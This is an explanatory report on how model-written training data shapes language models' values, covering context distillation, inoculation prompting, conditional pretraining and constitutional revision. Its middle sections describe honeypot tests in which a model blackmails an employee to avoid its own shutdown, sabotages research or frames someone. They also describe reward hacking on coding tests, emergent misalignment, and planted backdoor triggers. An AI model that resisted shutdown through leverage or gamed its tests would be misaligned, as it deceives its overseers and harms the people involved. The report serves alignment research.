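# Controlling the Values in Training Data That Language Models Write

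## How models write training data and where values enter it

Synthetic data is text that a language model writes and that developers then use to train a model. The model that writes the text is the generator (called the "teacher" in some papers), and the model trained on it is the student. They may be different systems or the same system at different times. Synthetic data carries values, meaning the priorities and stances that show when answers could reasonably differ, such as putting honesty above advantage or favoring one political view over another. A large batch of answers about money, illness or work always contains a pattern of priorities, whether or not a developer chose it.

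### Why developers use it, and at which stages

Developers turned to synthetic text because the web lacks much of what they need. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company PleIAs and several universities, gives three reasons: developers have little control over what crawled pages contain, some site owners now block crawlers, and the pages contain little explicit reasoning. A language model can write worked solutions or long documents on request. The PleIAs team generated almost 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles and trained small models on that text alone, with no later finetuning. On multiple-choice tests, the models scored 4.7 points lower than Qwen3-0.6B, an open model trained on far more text.

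Most developers mix synthetic and natural text over several training stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data for every stage of one model family. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly natural text. Midtraining adds 100 billion tokens of more selective material, including instructions and reasoning traces. Supervised finetuning (SFT) then teaches the model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

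Synthetic text can enter at any of these stages. For pretraining, generators rephrase web pages or write textbook chapters, the two kinds of text that *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared. Midtraining data can be mostly synthetic. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives a share of about 80% of 1,150 billion tokens for a bilingual Korean and English model. For SFT the generator writes example answers, and for DPO it writes pairs of answers, both in much smaller quantities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects the models trained on it, followed the Olmo 3 recipe with 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs. In RL the student writes the answers itself, and the synthetic part consists of tasks and scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes systems that generate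 such material before, during and after a training run. One of them, WebRL, turns a model's failed attempts into new tasks.

### One example through the pipeline

Suppose a developer wants a student that gives sound advice to people under pressure. The scenario prompt, x, is a message from a technician in a food plant who forgot two temperature checks on a cold store. An inspector comes tomorrow, and the technician asks whether to fill in plausible figures. One answer says the technician should mark the checks as missed and tell the supervisor, because inspectors compare the log with the sensor's memory and people lose their jobs over false entries. Another gives the same advice because somebody will rely on the log to decide whether the food is safe to sell. Both answers are correct, but the first gives priority to the technician's own interest, while the second gives priority to honesty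 and the people who will eat the food. A student trained on thousands of answers of the first kind may learn that falsifying records is a mistake only when somebody can check them.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, builds data of this kind, starting with the prompts, x. Claude receives a summary of the behaviour that worries the developers, together with the company's constitution, a written statement of how the model should behave and why. It lists relevant principles, then types of prompt for each principle, then scenarios that test the principle. A further pass makes the messages more realistic, since generated users tend to introduce themselves by name and explain too much. If the list of scenarios leaves out a dilemma, the training data will lack it too, however good the answers are. The mix of questions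 can also teach a stance even when the questions have no moral content. The PleIAs team wrote 20% of its queries so that the right response is a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The reason given in *It's All Training* is that a corpus in which every question has a confident answer teaches the student always to answer.

The generator then writes an answer y ~ G(y | x, c), given x and an instruction c. The instruction, which might ask for transparency or for open reasoning about honesty, is the most direct means of control in the pipeline, but the generator's own habits also affect the answer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, says that synthetic examples mentioning a date cutoff were associated with students that invented cutoff dates and opened their answers with "As an AI language model...", so the developers removed those examples. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical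 Report* (2026) warns that a task the generator cannot solve in one go becomes a source of biased text, so the team splits such tasks or strengthens the generator.

Developers can also change the generator itself. They can add a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that makes a trait stronger or weaker, or they can retrain the generator for the purpose. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) rewarded a generator for the effect of its examples on the student. SFT on those examples alone embedded a QR code in the student's weights. The method accepts any differentiable measure of the student, so developers could in principle use a measure of some value instead.

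Next, a fresh instance of the model receives x, y and the relevant part of the constitution, and rewrites the answer as y′. This rewrite is a form of constitutional critique, and it can replace the technician's reason for honesty without changing the advice. A filter then computes a score s(x, y′) and keeps the example if the score reaches a threshold. The scoring question matters a great deal, because a judge model that checks only whether the answer discourages falsification will pass both of the answers above.

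The developer mixes the surviving examples with other data. The proportions also affect the model's values, because a small amount of conflicting data can undo the effect of good value data in the same run. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a set of rules, the Charter, then finetuned it on examples in which obeying the Charter and maximising profit led to the same action. After this, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. Small amounts of conflicting data in the finetuning mix undid this effect, although the model still stated the Charter's motives when asked.

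In training proper, SFT adjusts the student to minimise −log p(y′ | x), that is, to make the rewritten answer likely given the scenario. The instruction c has dropped out of the formula. Generating with an instruction and training without it is context distillation, and its purpose is that the student should behave as if instructed when no instruction is there. DPO needs a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ and minimises

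−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

where p₀ is the student before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given change in the probabilities counts. What the student learns is the difference between the two answers. A pair made of the two replies to the technician would isolate the reason, since the advice is identical. In RL there is no y′ to copy, and the values sit in the scenarios and in the score.

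The student model may then write the next round of training data. In the post introducing its current constitution, Anthropic states that Claude uses the document to write conversations, responses and rankings of responses, all of which can be used to train future versions. Errors can also pass from one round to the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists the amplification of bias among the risks of synthetic data. Drift, an unintended change in values, can therefore build up over successive rounds even if each one looked harmless.

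| Point in the pipeline | Choice that affects values | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text, before the pipeline starts | How the text portrays people, institutions and AI systems | Rewriting documents or adding new ones |
| Choice of generator | Whose habits the data will contain | Picking another model; training the generator on its effect on the student |
| Drawing the scenario prompt x | Which dilemmas occur, and how often refusal or doubt is the right response | Deriving scenarios from a constitution; quotas |
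| Writing the answer y | What the instruction c asks for; which traits are active in the generator | Instructions; steering vectors |
| Rewriting y into y′ | The standard that the rewriter applies | Constitutional critique |
| Filtering | What the score rewards | Judge models, preference models, thresholds |
| Mixing | Share of value data, and conflicts with the rest | Changing proportions; adding documents that explain the intended values |
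| Training the student | Whether an instruction is present; which loss or reward applies | Context distillation; inoculation prompting (asking for an unwanted trait during training, so that it does not become the default); preventative steering (adding a trait's vector only during training) |
| Next round | Whether the student becomes the generator | Testing values between rounds; keeping an outside source of data |

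### Holding values fixed and shifting them

Developers intervene at these points either to preserve the student's values or to change them. Often the data is meant to teach mathematics, coding or a company's products without affecting values, so developers test the student's values before and after training and hope to find no difference. When developers want to change a value, they look for that change in situations unlike the training data as well, and for as little other change as possible.

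Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, offer evidence that training data without value content can still change a model's values. They ran nearly the same pipeline twice, once with Claude's constitution as the reference document and once with a handbook on careful work that contained no values. Each run produced about 18,000 documents. They then trained small add-ons to otherwise frozen models on each set. The constitution set made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The handbook set made them less resistant and also sharply reduced refusals of harmless requests. The reference document was the only substantive difference between the runs, so it accounts for the contrast in results. The weakening under the handbook is the more awkward result for developers, because nothing in that text argued for compliance.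 The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the effects outside the main test model were smaller and more variable, so it is unclear how large the problem is in bigger models. Still, a developer who wants to hold values fixed has to measure them, even when the training data seems unrelated to values.

### From eighty answers to constitutions

Work on shifting values through small datasets goes back to OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison chose sensitive topics, wrote down the desired position on each, and finetuned GPT-3 models on 80 question-and-answer examples. A hired professional writer wrote the answers, so the data was not synthetic. Seventy questions covered broad subjects, and ten targeted topics on which the model had done badly. Human raters who did not know which model had produced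 a text found the finetuned models closer to the intended positions, and the gain grew with model size, up to 175 billion parameters. Finetuning on a control set of neutral book and encyclopedia passages also lowered toxicity, but by less. Most capability scores stayed within 1% of the original. The finetuning also replaced an old bias with a new one, as "Tomboy" appeared among the top descriptions of women. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge that the positions came from a U.S. perspective.

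In *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024) at IBM Research replaced the human writer with a model. They cut a document into chunks and had Mixtral-8x7B write questions and answers about each chunk for SFT. For DPO, it wrote pairs of answers, one that agreed with the values in the chunk and one that contradicted them. IBM's 46-page business conduct guidelines yielded 123,000 SFT samples and 164,000 preference samples, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights yielded 64,000 and 76,000. A judge model compared the resulting versions of Mistral-7B with alternatives. On the conduct guidelines, the SFT version won 60% of comparisons and the version trained with both SFT and DPO won 62%, against 52% for a model that had trained on the raw text and could look up passages. On the Declaration, DPO did not improve the results. The test questions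 came from the same generated pool as the training questions, so the scores measure how faithfully the trained model reproduces the document's positions, and barely measure what it would do in a new situation.

Pipelines like the one above have replaced both designs, at least at Anthropic. The generator now writes scenarios as well as answers, and a second pass revises them. Anthropic also replaced its source document, a list of standalone principles, with a long text that explains its reasons, because it believes a model needs the reasons to generalise to situations the rules don't cover. The data also takes more forms. Kutasov and colleagues combine chat examples with synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which is training on model-written articles, stories and reports that resemble pretraining text. They follow both with RL.

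### The agentic misalignment evaluation

Testing whether such data changes a model's behavior in new situations requires a scenario unlike the data. The most common test in this literature comes from a case study that Anthropic released in 2025. In its fictional scenario, the model works as a company's email agent with a goal set by its system prompt, which in one version is to serve American interests. The emails it reads show that the company is about to decommission and replace it, and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the shutdown, is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the shutdown, raise legitimate objections, or comply. The result is the share of runs in which the model blackmails Kyle.

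Kutasov and colleagues often report an average over three such scenarios, which they call honeypots: blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime. They attribute the failures to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. In their account, when the model was given an agent's task, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned about AI characters from pretraining text. The research sabotage scenario supports this explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

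The blackmail test is informative mainly when the training data contains nothing like it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell to near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, a concern that Lowet and Kurzeja raise about misalignment evaluations in general. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pretraining predates the scenario's publication, so the models could not have known it in advance, though they could still have suspected a test. A ten-point drop also means different things in different experiments, because Claude Sonnet 4 began at 22% on the average of three scenarios, while one series of experiments with constitution documents began at 65% on blackmail alone.

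## Instructions given when data is generated and when it is trained on

An instruction can enter the pipeline at two points: when the generator writes an answer, and when the student trains on it. Let c be the instruction at writing, as before, and c′ the instruction at training, where either may be empty. SFT then minimises

−log p(y | x, c′), where y ~ G(y | x, c)

The student learns most from answers that are unlikely given its prompt, c′. If c′ already makes the answer likely, training changes the weights very little. If c′ is empty, the student can fit the answer only by changing how it behaves without instructions, and that change tends to carry over to other prompts.

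| Instruction at writing | Instruction at training | Method | What the student mainly learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Plain self-training | Very little, apart from what a filter selects |
| Present | Removed | Context distillation | To behave by default as if instructed |
| Present | Present | Training with the prompt kept | To behave this way when the instruction appears |
| None | Added | Inoculation prompting | Whatever the instruction leaves unexplained in the data |

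### No instruction at either point

When a model trains on its own unfiltered answers, the expected update is zero, because each answer appears in the data as often as the model already gives it. Filtering the answers adds some information. If a share r of the answers passes the filter, their distribution differs from the model's original one by −log₂ r bits of Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If a model misbehaves in 22% of its answers and trains on the other 78%, the filter adds only 0.36 bits per answer, however long the answers are.

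Kutasov and colleagues tested such a filter. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios built like the honeypot evaluations. A judge model kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant did not take the misaligned action, and they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these. Its misalignment rate on the three test honeypots fell from 22% to 15%, a small gain given that every example showed the right action in a situation very close to the test. Filtering by the score of the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning did even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this preference model, like Claude itself at the time, was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in such situations.

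One of the unprompted answers suggests what was missing. An assistant that assesses damage to fishing vessels reads staff emails proposing that it sabotage a rival system. It lists its goals, weighs vessel safety against downtime, and refuses in a single sentence near the end. Most of the text the student learns to reproduce is about the goals.

### An instruction at writing only

Kutasov and colleagues then changed how the model wrote the answers by adding an instruction about values to the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. They removed the instruction before training. The judge again kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. With the best instruction, the misalignment rate fell to about 3%, and enlarging the dataset from about 29 million to 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. When they cut some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each,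 the results were similar, so the gain does not come from more examples.

The action was the same with and without the instruction, so the gain must come from the rest of the answer. Under the best instruction, an assistant tempted to alter performance data reasons that this would falsify records, acknowledges that the metric is unfair, and decides to argue against it through proper channels. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the student benefits from seeing admirable reasons. These reasons appear in the visible answer, since extended thinking was off in all of these datasets. The instructed answers also differ more from the student's own habits than the filtered ones do, so the student can learn more from each example. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

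Kutasov and colleagues compared several instructions:

- The best one, which they call the conglomerate, asks the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act transparently within rules and norms, and oppose deception. When a rule seems unjust, the model should argue loudly for changing it but leave the final decision to humans.
- Six narrower instructions cover deference to human judgment, transparency, established norms, honesty, uncertainty, and open objection to unjust rules.
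- The "ruthless" instruction tells the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals and to consider its own long-term interests.

The conglomerate is longer than the narrower instructions and covers more kinds of reasoning, so its lead does not show which element matters. The developers used the ruthless instruction differently, placing it before highly aligned answers during training. It makes misaligned behaviour more likely and aligned answers less likely, so the model has to change more to produce an aligned answer. Kutasov and colleagues report that this lowers the misalignment rate further. However, all of these datasets resemble the test, and a much smaller set of "difficult advice" conversations that did not resemble it matched the best of them.

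### The context distillation loss

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) credits context distillation, the method behind these results, to Askell and colleagues in 2021 and Snell and colleagues in 2022. The aim is to bring the model without the instruction, p_θ(· | x), close to the same model with it, p(· | x, c). Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, write the loss in two forms. In the off-policy form, the instructed model writes the answers:

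L_off = E over y ~ p(· | x, c) of Σₜ KL( p(· | x, c, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) )

In the on-policy form, the student writes them without the instruction:

L_on = E over y ~ p_θ(· | x) of Σₜ KL( p_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | x, c, y₍<t₎) )

Here y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before position t. The instructed model stays fixed during each update because training could otherwise close the gap by teaching it to ignore the instruction.

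Ordinary SFT on instructed answers is a sampled version of L_off, because the expected value of −log p_θ(y | x) equals the divergence plus the instructed model's entropy, which training does not change. The off-policy loss penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the instructed model would write. The on-policy loss penalises the student for writing text that is unlikely under the instructed model. On-policy training therefore corrects the student's own mistakes, but the student has to write new answers throughout training.

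If distillation has fully succeeded, putting the instruction back in the prompt should not change the student's answers. *When Context Returns* (2026) calls this property context invariance and tests it in 14 configurations, across several model families and tasks in system-prompt following, text games and mathematics. In some configurations the restored instruction still improved the answers, a sign that the student had absorbed only part of it. In others it made the student worse, turning correct answers into wrong ones. The tasks measured accuracy, so it is an open question how often a student trained on honest answers becomes less honest when a prompt asks it to be honest. Repeating the distillation is also risky. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that several rounds with a harmless cue can weaken a model's refusals.

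### Open Character Training

The honeypot experiment used Anthropic's own models and concerned one kind of failure. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) applied context distillation to whole personalities and released the code, data and weights. Their method has three steps.

1. **Constitution.** For each persona, the researchers write about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They made eleven personas. Three concern values directly: one loves all living beings, one puts the flourishing of humanity first, and one is misaligned and hides harm in advice that looks helpful.
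2. **Preference pairs.** GLM-4.5-Air, a larger open model, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers in character. The student (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B) answers the same questions without the constitution. DPO treats the in-character answer as preferred and the student's own answer as rejected. The questions come from a general dataset and from a set written to bring out each statement in the constitution, which made training much more efficient.
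3. **Introspective data.** The model that comes out of DPO writes about itself, for instance in a Wikipedia-style biography. Ten such prompts, with 1,000 answers each, give 10,000 texts. The model also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. SFT on these 12,000 transcripts is meant to teach details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

The second step uses a different model to generate answers, so the two answers in a pair differ in which model wrote them as well as in the instructions it was given. DPO can therefore teach GLM's habits along with the persona, which matters for interpreting one of the main results. Maiya and colleagues had each model choose between two traits from a list of about 150 and act one out, while a judge model guessed which it had chosen. The three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training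 on the loving constitution. The constitution probably explains much of this convergence, but learning from the same teacher may also have contributed.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether the trained characters persisted by telling the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, then using a classifier to identify the persona from the answer. Models that had the constitution only in their system prompt often went back to a generic assistant style. On average, the finetuned models kept the persona better than both these models and those controlled by activation steering, and the introspective step helped. Its effect was clearer in a second test, in which the original model wrote the first reply and the finetuned model continued. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after all three steps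 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen, and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

A judge model also rated the fully trained models more coherent than prompted versions in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma, which was already good at playing a persona from a prompt. Against activation steering, the fully trained models won between 78% and 94% of comparisons. The judge was GLM-4.5-Air, which had also written the preferred training answers, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based judging may be circular.

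They also tested three personas on five standard benchmarks and report notable losses only for the misaligned one, whose constitution calls for subtly wrong advice. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, Qwen fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and to 47.4% with the loving one, well beyond the margin of error. A drop of that size should matter to a developer who wants an honest model, even though Qwen gained about ten points on another benchmark.

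All three student models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The experiments mostly measure manner, such as tone and preferred traits, and in the paper's opening example the original model and five personas all decline to say where to buy steroids. The results are good evidence that distillation fixes a character more firmly than a prompt does, but much weaker evidence about whether a model with the flourishing persona would refuse to blackmail Kyle.

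### The same instruction at both points

Developers sometimes keep the instruction in place during training because they want the behaviour to depend on the prompt. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to write in capitals when the system prompt was "You are Alice", in Spanish when it was "You are Bob", and in ordinary English when it was "You are a helpful assistant". The model learned to associate capitals with Alice and Spanish with Bob. A company could in principle tie values to a prompt this way, but the model's values would then depend on whoever writes the prompt.

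If one model writes the answers and trains on them under the same instruction, the expected update is again zero. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, had to work around this. They told GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to respond truthfully to every other input. To make the answers differ from the model's usual output, they threw out any that contained a word beginning with "a". They also removed refusals, correct answers and hints that the error was deliberate. Then they trained GPT-4.1 on what remained, with the instruction still in place.

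The models were tested for emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The test uses open questions on unrelated subjects, such as how to make a quick buck. With the training instruction in the prompt, 11.6% of answers from the model trained on its own text were misaligned, even though the instruction was to answer everything except trivia truthfully and helpfully. The rate was 21.6% when Qwen3-32B had written the wrong answers used for training. With a harmless variant of the instruction, or one with the opposite meaning, the model trained on its own text gave no misaligned answers. The misalignment therefore depended on the training instruction but extended well beyond what the model had been instructed to do.

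Training on the model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 in a version with a longer instruction, but not Qwen3-32B. Across a range of datasets for these two models, misalignment was greater when the student was less likely to produce the training answers itself.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the answers in the training data unchanged but adds a request for their unwanted trait to the prompts, during training only. Tan and colleagues demonstrate it on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. After normal finetuning, GPT-4.1 also answers new prompts in capitalized Spanish. If the training prompts include "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model answers in English but still often uses capitals. An instruction about capitals instead suppresses the capitals but not the Spanish. The technique also works when the traits occur in separate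 examples. When half the dataset is in Spanish and half in French, adding the Spanish instruction only to the Spanish half produces a model that reliably answers in French.

The more serious test used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task) and unpopular tastes in art and music. In all three, the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced broad misalignment. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code, so a developer who wants secure code needs a different remedy. The result for unpopular tastes is odd because those answers are not malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still associates them with malice, and that the instruction accounts for that malice. If that is right, developers may find it hard to tell from reading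 the data which trait to name in the instruction.

In their account, the instruction narrows the gap between what the model expects and what the data contains, so there is less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Several controls support this. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code reduced misalignment, while a very similar prompt that didn't mention them did not. After the Alice and Bob training described above, "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish directly. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, so a learned association is not always enough. The effect of wording is hard to predict. Prompts that mentioned malice worked better than prompts that mentioned only evil.

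Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied cases in which developers cannot reward exactly what they want. To keep a model from learning to cheat on coding tests, they changed the training prompts to request code that works only on the provided test cases. In four settings the model learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the intended skill. They suggest choosing an instruction by how strongly it brings out the behaviour before training, since prompts that do so more strongly usually inoculate better against it.

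The same technique can weaken a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in training data. Tan and colleagues combined 6,000 insecure code samples that contained a trigger and 6,000 secure samples that did not. An instruction saying that the assistant is evil only when the prompt contains an unusual token largely disabled the trigger. The developer did not need to know the token or which examples were poisoned. Instructions that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

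Developers have to combine such methods with others. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested inoculation prompting on two 6.9-billion-parameter models whose pretraining data had been curated for alignment, and on an unfiltered model of the same size. It found no measurable interference between the prompting and the curation. Tan and colleagues studied inoculation only in SFT, but Anthropic has also used it in the reinforcement learning of its production models. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in that setting. Preventative steering follows similar reasoning but adds a vector to the model's activations instead of giving it an instruction.

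### Whether the trait returns with the instruction

Inoculated models can still produce the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that telling inoculated models in a system prompt that they write insecure code could still bring out broad misalignment. In the subtitle of their first version, they claimed that the method can "suppress" traits, but in the later version of *Inoculation Prompting*, published at ICLR, they claimed only that it can "reduce trait expression".

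Dubiński and colleagues found that the trait can easily return. They repeated the insecure code experiment on GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil" instruction, then tested the model with harmless system prompts. Even the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one finetuned on secure code.

In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer, among 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting request. When that request appeared at test time, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten gave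 the name in at most 1% of answers, and inoculation failed outright in one. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to close to 100%, far higher than without inoculation. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought back the persona, in up to 90% of answers in some models but never in others. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could also trigger it.

When the inoculation prompt instead asked for an answer that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, the persona disappeared in every run and came back only when a prompt was worded very similarly. Dubiński and colleagues tried only two instructions on this data, so they treat the results as examples of what can happen.

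Later work suggests that how strongly a prompt brings back the trait depends on its resemblance to the inoculation prompt, and that this resemblance lies partly in the model's internal activations. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's activations just before it answered under different test prompts with those under the inoculation prompt. Prompts that produced more similar activations brought back more of the trait, and this similarity predicted their strength better than comparisons of the text alone. This helps explain why a prompt with the opposite meaning can trigger the trait.

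When an inoculation prompt uses an invented word, ordinary words with similar meanings can also trigger misalignment. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used inoculation prompts containing a new token that marked a quarantined environment. The researchers asked the models for synonyms of the token and put the most frequent ones into test prompts that did not contain the token itself. On questions like those in training, misalignment rose from 0.21 without a synonym to 0.38 with "sandbox", 0.43 with "simulation" and 0.51 with "quarantine". On questions unlike the training data, it rose from 0.17 to as much as 0.37.

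Other remedies for bad data have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt required answers in a code template. Inoculation still lowers the rate of bad behaviour in ordinary use, and including the model's reasoning in the training data also reduces, but does not eliminate, bad behaviour that appears only under certain prompts. However, a model that behaves well under the default prompt may still have the trait, so a developer who uses inoculation has to test the model with the original instruction, with paraphrases of it, and with unrelated prompts of similar form.

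*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a more direct repair. It collects the clean answers that an inoculated model gives without the inoculation prompt, then trains the model to give the same answers with the prompt. As in Anthropic's ruthless condition, good answers follow an instruction to behave badly. The tests cover three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and three harmful datasets. They include paraphrases of the prompt, because a repair that works only for the exact wording would leave the other triggers in place.

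### Labels during pretraining

Conditional pretraining applies the same idea much earlier. The developer labels stretches of pretraining text, and the model learns to predict each stretch given its label. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used two labels, one for good text and one for bad. The model can then learn from bad text without producing similar text by default. As in inoculation, the label is absent when the text is written and present during training, but here the developer also supplies the good label when the model is used.

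Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the benefit with a corpus drawn from Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has to infer the source f from the text so far:

p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) = Σ_f p(xₜ | x₍<t₎, f) · p(f | x₍<t₎)

Whoever writes the preceding text controls the last factor, so a few Reddit-like sentences can make the model write like Reddit. A model that is given f directly doesn't have to infer it. The equation may also help explain why inoculated models relapse. A prompt that resembles the inoculation prompt may raise the probability the model assigns to being in the context where the trait belonged.

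With only two labels, a developer would have to decide before pretraining what counts as good text, and would have to pretrain again to change that decision. Castillo and colleagues therefore built a vocabulary of 844 labels from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into parts that people can often interpret. Their model, Mancelle-3B, processes the labels in a separate encoder. The part that generates text receives information from this encoder but sends none back, so nothing in a conversation can directly alter the labels. They also spliced unrelated passages together in the training data, so that the model would have to rely on the labels because the preceding text was a poor guide to what came next. When nobody sets the labels, the model predicts them itself.

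Castillo and colleagues report that Mancelle-3B responds to steering more strongly than Pythia-2.8B, a comparable open model, and resists being steered back by adversarial prompts. Its steering was only competitive with that of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but it was much more robust and was trained on less than 5% as many tokens. A 400-million-parameter version also beat a conventional model with the same size and training recipe, which is better evidence that the design accounts for the gain. Developers still have to decide which values to set. The attacks in these tests came through the model's text inputs. Someone with access to the label channel could steer the model towards bad behaviour as easily as the developer steers it away.

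## Rewriting and selecting the model's answers

Instructions influence an answer while the generator is writing it. Once the answer is written, developers can also have a model rewrite it, or score it to decide whether to keep it in the dataset. Rewriting can add a value that the draft lacked, whereas selection can only change how often each kind of answer appears.

### Critique and revision

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used critique and revision to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's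 privacy. When they instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk.

The training data includes only the user's request and the revised answer. It leaves out the principle and the critique, as context distillation leaves out the instruction, so the student learns to give the revised answer directly.

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, many of them similar. They used 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these and a model wrote the rest. The answer to each prompt went through four revisions in a row, each guided by a principle drawn at random. The researchers then finetuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, along with the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts, which they included to preserve helpfulness.

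The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Each further revision raised the harmlessness scores given by a preference model trained on human comparisons, but lowered the helpfulness scores. Bai and colleagues warn that such scores become less reliable as they rise, so the benefit of the later revisions is uncertain. Using more principles made the answers more varied but did not improve harmlessness. Crowdworkers judged the finetuned model more harmless than the purely helpful model, but less harmless than a model trained on human labels for both qualities. They judged it less helpful than both of those models.

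Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision with no critique first. This gave worse results for small models but made almost no difference for large ones. When they read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, they found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally better than the drafts. They kept the critiques partly because they may make the model's reasoning more transparent, but an inaccurate critique is poor evidence of why the model changed its answer.

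### How the practice has changed

The 2022 principles mostly named harms to remove. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, gives choosing the least racist or sexist response as an example of this older kind of principle. Anthropic has trained Claude with versions of the method since 2023, and its standard for a good answer has changed a lot. The current constitution includes reasons, which a model can also use to improve an answer that contains nothing harmful.

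Other researchers have changed the procedure. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critique must list the specific changes required, and the revising model may make only those changes. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) adds an earlier step in which the model decides whether to revise the answer or keep it. If it revises, the prompt tells it not to over-correct or lose what was useful in the answer. This addresses the loss of helpfulness in the original method, which revised every draft four times whether or not it needed revision.

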